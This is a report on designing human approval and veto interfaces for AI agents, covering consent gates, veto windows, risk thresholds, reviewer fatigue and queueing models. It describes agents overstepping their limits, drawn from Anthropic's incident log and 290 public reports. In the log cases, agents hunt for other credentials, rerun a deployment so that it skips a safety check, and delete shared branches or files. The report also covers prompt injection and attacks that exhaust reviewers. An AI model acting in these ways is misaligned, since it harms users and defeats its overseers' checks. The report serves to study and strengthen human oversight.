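# Human approval and veto interfaces for AI actions: design for precision and speed

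## What it means to approve, modify or veto an AI action

An approval interface lets a person allow, change or stop an action that an AI system is about to take. It matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. An approval request is a message that holds an action back until a person, called the reviewer, answers it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 stop during a task to let a person decide about an action. Every request takes up the reviewer's time, but it protects only if the answer is right, so designers have to care about both speed and accuracy.

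### One request, from proposal to feedback

Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its maker, Anthropic, keeps a log of cases of its agents misbehaving. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from that log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers keep local copies on their own machines, and the team shares remote copies on a server. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

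An agent can be made to get permission before it deletes anything. The language model inside the agent only writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a command and its parameters, and an ordinary program around the model runs the command. That program can first check the call against a set of rules. If the rules require human review, the program holds the call and puts a request on the reviewer's screen.

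The reviewer might now see the bare command, with forty branch names on one line, or a table listing each branch's author and the date of its last change, with a note that the deletion will affect the whole team. After she answers, the program runs the call as it then stands. If a colleague has added work to one of the branches since the table appeared, what happens will differ slightly from what she approved.

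The last step is feedback. The reviewer needs to know which branches were deleted and how to restore one. The agent needs the result too, especially after a refusal, because it will probably try something else. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate model reviews actions in place of a person. When it refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to a human.

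Approving an action releases it unchanged. Modifying it changes its parameters, for instance by removing three branches from the list, and releases the altered version. Vetoing it prevents it from running. An approval also has a scope, which both people and software misjudge. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated reviewer had let through and found that, in most cases, the model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorised the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

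### Consent and exception

The branch request works by consent, so nothing happens until the reviewer approves it. The same deletion could run under veto by exception. The screen would then announce that the agent will delete forty branches after a sixty-second wait, called the veto window, and offer a button to cancel. Both screens could show the same list and much the same buttons, but if the reviewer doesn't respond, the deletion waits under consent and goes ahead under veto by exception.

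Engineers drew this distinction long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of sharing work between an operator and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied the scale to automation in general in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level one the person does everything. On the next three levels the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person consents. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level seven upwards the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether the person is told afterwards.

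One agent usually works at several of these levels. A coding agent may read files without telling anybody, but ask before running a command unless the user has permanently approved it. The levels therefore describe individual actions better than whole agents.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided automation into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the branch case, the agent completed the first three alone. It had decided that "branches" meant the remote ones before a request could appear, and the reviewer would see only the result of that decision. Consent at the fourth stage therefore guarantees her a chance to stop the action, but she may not be able to see what is wrong with it, or may not look closely when hurried. Separate experiments have examined these two problems.

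### The design choices behind a request

Most of the products in the survey by Wang and colleagues ask about a single command or call, but some ask about more. Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, presents a plan before it starts and the finished code change at the end. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can touch, and asks for wider permission when a command has to reach outside. The granularity of a request is the amount of activity that one answer covers. For the branch deletions, one answer could cover one branch, the whole command, or every deletion for the rest of the session. A reviewer who gives one answer for forty branches can easily overlook the one still in use, but if she is asked about each branch in turn, she will probably stop reading around the tenth request.

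An approval system must also determine when to ask a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses standing rules, set in advance for whole classes of actions. Rules that forbid an action apply first, then rules that allow it, and a person decides whatever remains. The scheme sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a similar approach to its customers in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Reading data needs no approval, minor changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers. AWS recommends using fixed rules to make the final decision on an action's tier, since an attacker could plant text that causes a language model to rate a dangerous action as harmless.

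Other products request approval when an action would cross the boundary of a sandbox. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The safety of this approach depends on the sandbox. If its settings let the agent reach the shared server, the agent can delete the branch without requesting approval.

The possible answers vary as much as the triggers. Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, offers two options. Under "user confirmation", the service pauses and passes the function's name and parameter values to the customer's application, which asks the user to answer yes or no. Under "return of control", the application receives the call itself and can check it, let the user edit the parameters, or reject it. If an agent asks to delete forty branches and the reviewer wants to keep three, a yes/no question forces her to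 refuse the whole batch and hope the agent's next attempt is better. If she can edit the request, she removes the three and approves the rest. Editing takes longer, though, and she may introduce errors of her own. The example for inactive projects in *Add Human in the Loop to your automation*, from the task-list application Todoist, replaces yes and no with buttons for archiving the projects, deleting them and doing nothing. Archiving is a useful third option because it tidies the list without destroying anything.

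Many products add an option that also covers later requests, usually "always allow". Wang and colleagues found that this is the most common way of reducing interruptions, and they think it has the worst long-term effect on security, because each click expands what the agent may do without asking and users rarely narrow those permissions later. AWS advises its customers to tie each lasting permission to a specific command, resource or parameter pattern, to keep it revocable, and never to approve all future operations of a type. For example, a permission to delete branches that the user created and has already merged would follow this advice, but a permission for all deletions would not.

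How much the reviewer sees depends heavily on the product. Wang and colleagues describe approval prompts that give no context. Many coding agents show the raw command, which programmers can judge but most other people cannot. More informative requests include an explanation of the risk, a side-by-side comparison of old and new text, or a summary that the reader can expand. Wang and colleagues note that plans and file edits come with the fullest displays, while requests to run single commands, which are the most frequent, tend to show the least.

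Systems handle unanswered approval requests in different ways. A Todoist automation waits. Temporal, which sells software for running long processes, documents an agent that can wait for hours, days or indefinitely and that cancels a risky action if the time limit runs out. AWS recommends passing an overdue request to a second reviewer or to management, and falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation. All three still require consent before the action runs. If the action ran when time expired, the same screen would become a veto by exception, and the reviewer might not notice the change.

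Documentation is an imperfect guide to how approval works in practice. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the application to revoke access to a folder. They could not inspect the internal workings of either product, and both may have changed since. Still, products counted as offering approval, such as the 15 out of 21, may not send every action of the relevant kind to a person.

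### Wrong answers and what they cost

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is the approval of a harmful action, such as a deletion that destroys a colleague's unfinished work. A false veto blocks an action that was harmless and wanted. A reviewer could eliminate misses by vetoing everything, or false vetoes by approving everything, so either rate means little without the other.

Anthropic published the false-veto and miss rates for its automated reviewer. A quick, cautious first pass blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions taken from employees' sessions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real cases of overreach, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. A slower second pass re-examines only the actions the first has flagged. With both passes in place, false vetoes fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The sample of 52 is small and Anthropic sells the product, although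 it states the 17% plainly and warns against using the system in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. A false veto here usually means the agent has to try again, whereas a wrongly allowed action may be impossible to undo.

Correct answers also take time. Wang and colleagues note that a single instruction to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts, each of which interrupts the programmer's own work while the agent waits. As requests pile up, people pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. In August 2026, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% and gave habitual approval as a reason for making the automated reviewer the default on several plans. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high acceptance rate cannot by itself show how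 closely people read them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. It can occur even without a backlog of requests. A well-rested reviewer on her first request of the day shows it if she accepts the agent's label "old" as fact, or if she assumes that no warning means somebody has checked.

Wrong answers also have different causes. In a slip, she intends the right answer but gives the wrong one, for example by pressing Enter while the "Approve" button is highlighted when she means to refuse. In a mistake, she gives the answer she intended, but bases it on a false belief, such as that nobody uses these branches any more. A second prompt asking "Are you sure?" may catch a slip, but it will do little about a mistake because she already believes she is right. To deal with a mistake, she needs to see the date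 of the last change or have a way to restore the branch afterwards.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain systems for hiring staff or identifying people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and stresses that people can intervene only if they understand when to act and have the power to do so. Article 14 similarly requires that the people in charge be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance against a database, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately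 confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. That two-person check is approval by consent; for other high-risk systems, the article leaves open the choice between consent and exception. A coding agent that tidies up branches would normally fall outside the high-risk class. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses that the Act itself lists, and the later one to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

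## Models of when to ask a person and how long to wait

Whether an agent should stop for approval depends on how likely its action is to do harm, how likely the reviewer is to notice, and how much delay and work the check adds. Designers can weigh these factors together by comparing the expected value of asking with that of proceeding, where expected value is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The algebra is short, but most of the numbers it requires are hard to obtain.

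### The rule for one request

Take the agent that is about to delete forty branches. Let p be the chance that the deletion is harmful, L the loss if a harmful deletion goes through, and B the value of the deletion if it is harmless and wanted. If the agent never asks, the deletion is worth on average

(1 − p)·B − p·L

A reviewer changes both terms. She catches a harmful action with probability d and wrongly vetoes a harmless one with probability f. The request also costs c, which covers her time and the delay. The average becomes

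(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the rule. Asking pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the loss review prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes, including the loss from wanted actions the reviewer blocks by mistake.

Suppose, for example, that one action in 500 is harmful (p = 0.002), a harmful action costs $1,000, a wanted one is worth $5, and the reviewer wrongly vetoes 3% of harmless actions. Let c be $0.42, which is 33 seconds of work at about $46 an hour. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a median close to 33 seconds for one of four approval screens. The right side is then about $0.57. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions prevents an average loss of $1.80 per request, so asking is clearly worthwhile. If she catches only 13.6%,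 the benefit drops to $0.27 and asking costs more than it saves. The break-even catch rate is about 28%.

The agent could also be forbidden to take such actions at all, which is worth zero. With the good reviewer, asking beats both alternatives when p is between about 0.06% and 4.2%. Below that range the agent should act without asking, and above it the action is too dangerous even with the good reviewer checking. With the poor reviewer, the range shrinks to between 0.42% and 0.51%. A designer who expects such weak review has almost no use for an "ask" setting and would do better to choose between "allow" and "never" in advance.

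An earlier example of this approach in automation research is *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which proposed an expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for each, the harms of wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. The rule for approval requests can be read as a special case that compares a human reviewer with a "detector" that never raises an alarm, and so has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. The rule also counts the reviewer's time against asking.

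### From one action to a threshold

In practice nobody has a reliable value of p for each action. At best, an automated check gives every action a risk score, and someone has to choose the score above which the agent asks. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions under uncertainty, models the scores of harmful and harmless actions as two overlapping distributions. Harmful actions tend to score higher, but some harmless actions score high and some harmful ones score low. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more harmful actions but also sends more harmless ones to the reviewer. Reducing both errors at once requires a better score.

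The best threshold follows from the same rule, rearranged as odds. The agent should ask when

p/(1 − p) > (c + f·B) / (d·L − c)

Here p is the chance of harm given the score. The numerator is the loss from sending the reviewer a harmless action, and the denominator is the gain from sending her a harmful one. With the illustrative values and the good reviewer, an action can skip review only if its score is at least three times as common among harmless actions as among harmful ones. With the poor reviewer, the agent should ask only if the score is at least twice as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. The right threshold for the automated check therefore depends on how good the reviewer is.

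*Systems with Human Monitors* reached a similar conclusion about alarms by modelling an automated monitor and a human operator as two detectors that receive partly overlapping, noisy information. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the automated monitor its best balance of detections and false alarms. In the model, that threshold is not best for the monitor and the human together, because the result depends heavily on how the operator responds to alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* (2007) describes one reason, the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people act on alarms less as false alarms become more frequent. By producing more false alarms, a cautious threshold can thus lower d, which the designer treated as fixed when choosing the threshold.

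Even a low false-alarm rate produces many unnecessary alerts at scale. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a 1% rate means one such alert in 100 harmless actions, but 10,000 in a million.

### Why asking about everything can catch less

Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a risk score places eight of the ten among the riskiest 100. A reviewer who sees only those 100 and catches 90% of the harmful ones stops about seven. If she sees all 1,000 and her catch rate falls to 13.6%, she stops between one and two. These numbers are invented, but the general rule is that sending every action to a person stops more harmful actions only if the catch rate under the full load exceeds the catch rate under the light load multiplied by the share of harmful actions that the score picks out. In this example, that threshold is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

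The argument depends on the score being useful for finding harmful actions. If the score were no better than chance, the 100 selected actions would contain one harmful action on average, and even the tired reviewer would catch more by reviewing every action.

Fatigue also means that an action must be more likely to be harmful before it is worth asking about. In the example, the catch rate falls by about 0.00085 with each request beyond the first 100. The existing requests include eight harmful actions, so adding one more request reduces the expected number caught among them by about 0.007. To make up for that, the new action must have roughly a 0.8% chance of being harmful. With the same good reviewer, the rule for a single request set the threshold at 0.06% because it did not account for the attention that other requests need.

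Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect for coding agents. Turan assembled 125 possible actions and labelled them by hand: 42 safe, 52 requiring approval and 31 that a guard should block. Most were deliberately difficult. Some hid a destructive command in encoded text, and others looked frightening but were harmless. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Every action at or above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests was

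r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, she makes no errors in the first 25 requests. Her accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further request, and from the 65th onwards she catches one dangerous action in five. Turan varied the threshold and the capacity, and counted the dangerous actions that got through because the guard never escalated them or the reviewer missed them.

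| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Because of fatigue, escalating everything let through more danger at every capacity than escalating about two-thirds of actions. The best share is still high because the score separates these difficult actions poorly. In a separate analysis without fatigue, which counted letting through an action the guard should have blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

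Turan tested no human reviewers. The model has an optimum below full escalation because it assumes that reviewers get steadily worse, as Turan acknowledges, and its formula has no term for rest. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, so losses would be higher with real people who tire in the same way. All the results come from one set of actions, labelled by one person. Some of the "dangerous" labels are open to dispute, because when a language model judged the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer, it called 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one.

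Turan credits the idea of a reviewer whose accuracy depends on workload to an earlier paper, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which trains an AI system to decide which cases to hand to a human expert. The expert's performance first improves as she warms up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. This expert is also simulated, and the model leaves out short-term recovery.

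*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to evidence from people. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and reviewers left fewer comments as they gained experience. They may have become less attentive, or the agents' code may have improved. The study did not directly measure code quality, so it cannot show whether reviewers missed more errors.

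Attackers can also exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear out a reviewer with a capacity of 25. If the guard escalates 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions, then becomes steadily more likely to succeed, so a selective guard delays the attack but doesn't prevent it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

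The same document records Microsoft's position, in a response to a US government consultation, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Microsoft sells a product with such approvals, but its position has some independent support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more than blanket oversight at a 1% false-positive rate, and cautions that the gain may not hold at other thresholds.

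### Waiting for an answer

A reviewer can have enough hours in her day for every request and still keep agents waiting. If 100 requests arrive each hour and each takes 33 seconds, they fill 3,300 of the 3,600 seconds, or 92% of her time. The simplest standard model of a queue, M/M/1, assumes that one person handles requests in order of arrival, that requests arrive at random, and that the time each one needs varies widely around its average. The mean time from request to answer is then

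1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests she could answer in an hour of uninterrupted work, here about 109, and λ is the number that arrive. The difference is about nine an hour, which gives 6.6 minutes. She spends 33 seconds of that on the request itself, and for the other six minutes the request waits behind others. On average, eleven requests are open at any moment.

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time | Mean time from request to answer |
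|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% | 1.0 minutes |
| 80 | 73% | 2.1 minutes |
| 100 | 92% | 6.6 minutes |
| 105 | 96% | 15 minutes |
| 108 | 99% | 55 minutes |

Increasing the workload by 8%, from 100 requests an hour to 108, makes the wait eight times as long. Above 109 an hour, the queue grows without limit. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams, shows the same steep rise in waiting time for a team with two reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review, and notes that each additional agent makes it worse.

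When a reviewer is close to capacity, small improvements can shorten waits a lot. If a clearer screen cut the average review from 33 seconds to 25, the time to an answer at 100 requests an hour would fall from 6.6 minutes to 1.4. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue instead would cut it to about 42 seconds.

The variation between requests matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the time a request waits before anyone looks at it:

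waiting time = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). M/M/1 corresponds to v = 1. If every review took exactly 33 seconds, v would be zero and the total time to an answer would fall to 3.6 minutes. If most requests took a few seconds and a few took many minutes, so that v rose to 3, it would be nearly 13 minutes. A reviewer's average speed therefore says little about how long agents wait for her.

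A queue can also change how carefully people review. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that extra time on a review finds further errors, but fewer with each additional minute. In a simplified version of their model, a reviewer who spends t seconds on a request catches a harmful action with probability

d(t) = 1 − e^(−κt)

where κ describes how quickly she finds errors. If she catches 90% in 33 seconds, and her time costs $46 an hour, the illustrative action with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1,000 loss deserves about 34 seconds. An action one-tenth as likely to be harmful deserves just over one second, which in practice means that nobody should ask her about it.

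When other requests are waiting, each second of review also delays them, so it carries a higher penalty. Doubling the penalty cuts the best review time from 34 seconds to 24 and lowers the catch rate from 91% to 82%. In Bartolucci and Vivo's full model, the queue determines the penalty. In one of their examples, work with a high risk of error becomes more common, careful reviews lengthen the queue, and reviewers respond by checking less. The error risk below which they leave work unchecked rises from about 11% to 33%. These reviewers aren't tired or biased, and are responding sensibly to the backlog. The result is theoretical and the parameters are chosen for illustration, but it implies that training reviewers to resist automation bias won't restore careful checking if the queue remains too long.

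### Consent gate or veto window

The choice between a consent gate and a veto window depends on how quickly reviewers answer. Let T be the length of the window, A(T) the share of requests that reviewers answer within it, W the average time to an answer under consent, and k the cost of each minute of delay. Let N be the net value of a completed review, leaving delay aside. With the good reviewer and the illustrative values, N is $1.80 − $0.57, or $1.23. Compared with letting the action run at once, the two designs are worth approximately

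consent: N − k·W

veto window: A(T)·N − k·T

The second line assumes a screen with only a cancel button, so that the action always waits for the full window.

The queue of 100 requests an hour provides a first test. There, 14% of answers arrive within one minute, 53% within five and 90% within fifteen. If a minute of delay costs two cents, consent is worth about $1.10 per request and a fifteen-minute veto window about $0.80. In this particular queue, shortening or lengthening the window doesn't help. A request that has already waited for ten minutes can still expect another 6.6, exactly like a new one, so if waiting made sense at the start it still makes sense now. Either consent or running the action immediately is always at least as good as the window. (If reviewers ignored expired requests, the queue would shorten and the window would look somewhat better than this.)

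A veto window becomes useful when a reviewer who hasn't answered is probably away. Suppose 70% of requests reach a reviewer at her desk, who answers as before, and 30% arrive when she has left for eight hours. The average time to an answer rises to about two and a half hours. Requiring consent now costs $1.74 more per request than it gains, whereas the fifteen-minute window is still worth about $0.47 because it gives a reviewer who is likely to answer soon time to do so, without delaying the action all night.

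Higher stakes reverse this result. If a harmful action would cost $100,000 because nobody could undo it, consent is worth about $176 per request and the window about $112, even with the same absences. The agent's lost hours cost far less than the harmful actions that the window would let run while the reviewer was away.

Once a time limit has expired, running the action is better than cancelling it for good when (1 − p)·B exceeds p·L, where p is the chance of harm, B is the value of a wanted action and L is the loss from a harmful one. If a wanted action is worth $5 and the chance of harm is 0.2%, the two sides are equal at a loss of about $2,500. The reviewer's skill doesn't affect this comparison because she hasn't looked at the action. AWS and Temporal both favour blocking or cancelling risky actions when time runs out, which in this example is right for losses above $2,500 but needlessly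 cautious for small ones.

Reversibility helps mainly by reducing L. If restoring a deleted branch costs $20, review prevents an average loss of less than four cents per request, so asking in advance isn't worthwhile in any form. An undo button then lets the reviewer veto the action after it has run, without delaying it. This works only if someone notices the error before the recovery period ends, and it doesn't help with an email that a customer has already read.

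Delay can also be dangerous. An agent that detects a stolen password may need to lock the account before the thief empties it, and k is then dollars per second rather than cents per minute. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an approval gate without exceptions can become unsafe in such cases. It would be safer to let the agent lock the account at once and give a person the power to unlock it, provided that locking an account by mistake does little damage.

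The length of a window need not be fixed. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) distinguishes delays of a set duration, delays that the software calculates, and delays that last until another party acknowledges the action. A calculated window could be longer for expensive actions, or could stop counting while the reviewer is offline. A longer wait gives colleagues more time to change a branch before the reviewer answers. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that controls what agents may execute, the software records a person's approval and then checks the action again under current conditions before releasing it. That check could detect the colleagues' changes if the rules covered them.

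### Assumptions and missing measurements

Some harmful actions are probably harder to catch than others, but the rule for one request treats them all as equally easy. If the most expensive errors are also the hardest to see, multiplying an average catch rate by an average loss overstates the value of review. Suppose half of all harmful actions cost $100 and the reviewer catches all of them, while the other half cost $1,900 and she catches 80%. Her average catch rate is 90% and the average loss is $1,000, as in the first example, but review prevents an average of $810 in losses per harmful action instead of $900. The rule also takes actions one at a time. Zhou and colleagues have built a separate model for how often to stop for confirmation in a long task.

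The catch rate d is the most important number and one of the least certain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants in a simulated day blocked 59.6% of an agent's overreach when every action needed their approval. That rate would justify asking in the illustrative case. But seven of the 18 actions in that simulation were overreach, and half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. Harmful requests were far more common in both experiments than in a job where one request in 500 is harmful, and people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones.

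It is even less clear how d changes with workload. Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions and proposed a study to obtain one. The finding that too many requests can reduce safety is a reason to be selective, but without that curve a company can't use the finding to decide whether its reviewers should see 20 requests a day or 200.

The chance of harm, p, is also hard to estimate, because a company's approval log records what reviewers decided but not whether they were right. The rate of refusals is therefore a poor substitute for p. Estimating p would require someone to re-examine a random sample of approved actions with plenty of time and full information. This would also reveal misses, and re-examining a similar sample of refused actions would reveal false vetoes. Losses are even harder to estimate, since a few rare disasters may account for most of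 the total and a sample of ordinary size may contain none.

The response curve A(T) should be the easiest quantity to obtain, because any product that issues approval requests can record when people answer them. Those records would need to separate people who were busy from people who were away, because the choice between consent and a veto window depends on that difference and an average response time doesn't show it.

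## Error records: how AI agents' mistakes differ from human operators'

The expected-value rule considers only a harmful action's probability and the loss it would cause, but whether a reviewer can catch the action also depends on the kind of error behind it. Most parts of approval screens, including the "Are you sure?" box, come from software that people operate by hand, and they suit the errors people make with a keyboard and mouse. Agents make some of the same errors, but in different proportions.

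### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman defined slips as right intentions with the wrong result and sorted them by cause. UXmatters (2020) gives examples of his types. In a capture slip, a familiar sequence of actions takes over. For example, a user closes a document she has edited for an hour and, when prompted to close without saving, clicks Yes without thinking. In a description slip, she performs the right action on the wrong object, such as deleting the file just below the one she meant.

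Another psychologist, James Reason, separated slips from lapses, which are failures of memory, such as forgetting to attach a file. MIT's course notes *User Interface Design & Implementation* describe a website for finding a meeting time, where half of a group marked the hours when they were busy instead of free. This was probably a mistake rather than a slip, since they had presumably clicked where they meant to.

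Data entry studies show roughly how often people slip. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023) pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed values into a database, 0.29% of the fields were wrong. When two people typed the same data independently and a third settled the disagreements, the rate was 0.14%. When staff first had to find the values in patients' medical records, the rate was 6.57%. That task requires searching and interpretation, so people can make mistakes as well as slips. Differences in how studies count errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more, but the rate for medical records was more than twenty times the rate for one person typing.

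Most errors in pure copying are slips. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports six errors in 1,100 manually entered values from lung tests. Five were typing errors, and the sixth recorded a man as a woman. Even a low error rate can affect many records when forms are long. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* describes a survey in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in which typists got an average of 0.7% of the fields about individuals wrong. Each individual's record had about 160 fields, so 24% of these records contained at least one error.

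People are much less reliable at inspecting work than at typing. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields.

### What a confirmation box catches

Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guide from the Windows 7 era, defines a confirmation as a box that appears as the direct result of a user's action and asks whether the user wants to proceed. The guide notes that the user obviously does, unless the click was an accident. A routine box therefore protects against little except accidental clicks, and users learn to dismiss it without reading if it appears often. In the unsaved document example, clicking Yes had become part of the habit that the box was supposed to interrupt.

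Microsoft recommends removing a confirmation box if users choose the same answer about 98% of the time, with possible exceptions for security, legal and safety questions. Claude Code users accept 93% to 97% of its prompts, which is close to that level. Microsoft also often recommends undo over confirmation. Windows, for example, usually deletes a file without a confirmation prompt because the user can recover it from the Recycle Bin.

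Approving an agent's action is a different task from confirming one's own, even when the prompts look alike. A user who has just pressed Delete knows what she meant to delete and only has to compare that with the name in the box. A reviewer did not choose the agent's action, so she has to work out what the command will do and whether it is what the user asked for.

### The four causes in Anthropic's log

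Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error and, instead of asking for permission, searched environment variables and settings files for other credentials. In another, a safety check stopped a deployment, and the agent reran the command with an option that skipped the check.

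The second cause, which Anthropic calls an honest mistake, is misjudging how far an action reaches. The agent may take a shared resource for a test copy, or a colleague's branch for its own. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page the agent reads. The last is a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. That is weak evidence about agents in general today, because it comes from the agent's maker and dates from the time of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which newer models have since replaced.

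None of the four causes is a slip. After a vague request to tidy up, the agent tried to delete the team's remote branches. It carried out its plan correctly, but the plan went beyond what the user had clearly asked for.

Another case in the log looks more like a slip. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A person could have caused the same damage by clicking the wrong row in a list, but she would still know which job she wanted, so a confirmation box naming the selected job would give her a chance to notice the mistake. The agent had nothing to compare its guess with, and asking it to confirm would probably produce the same guess again. The user could catch the error if the approval request showed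 the job's name and owner.

Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate what its automated reviewer should block. They show that such errors happen, but not how often.

### 290 reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection of 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. Harm had occurred in 158 of the reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set and then reviewed its labels.

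| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files it should have archived | 76 |
| The agent understood the task but widened its scope | 50 |
| The agent used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| The agent did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The agent followed an attacker's planted instructions | 21 |
| Rules, filters or sandboxes failed to stop the action | 147 |
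| The user had let actions run without individual approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt did not show what the action would do | 31 |

Many reports have several causes, so the counts overlap. In the 80 auto-approved cases, users had typically switched on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs everything without asking. A better-designed approval prompt could have helped them only by keeping them from switching prompts off. Zhong and colleagues attribute that choice to the effort of answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

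The 31 uninformative prompts showed a command but not its effects. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result, with an option not to be asked about the editing command again. A short command such as "python3 setup.py" can be just as hard to judge, because it looks routine but the script may contain any code.

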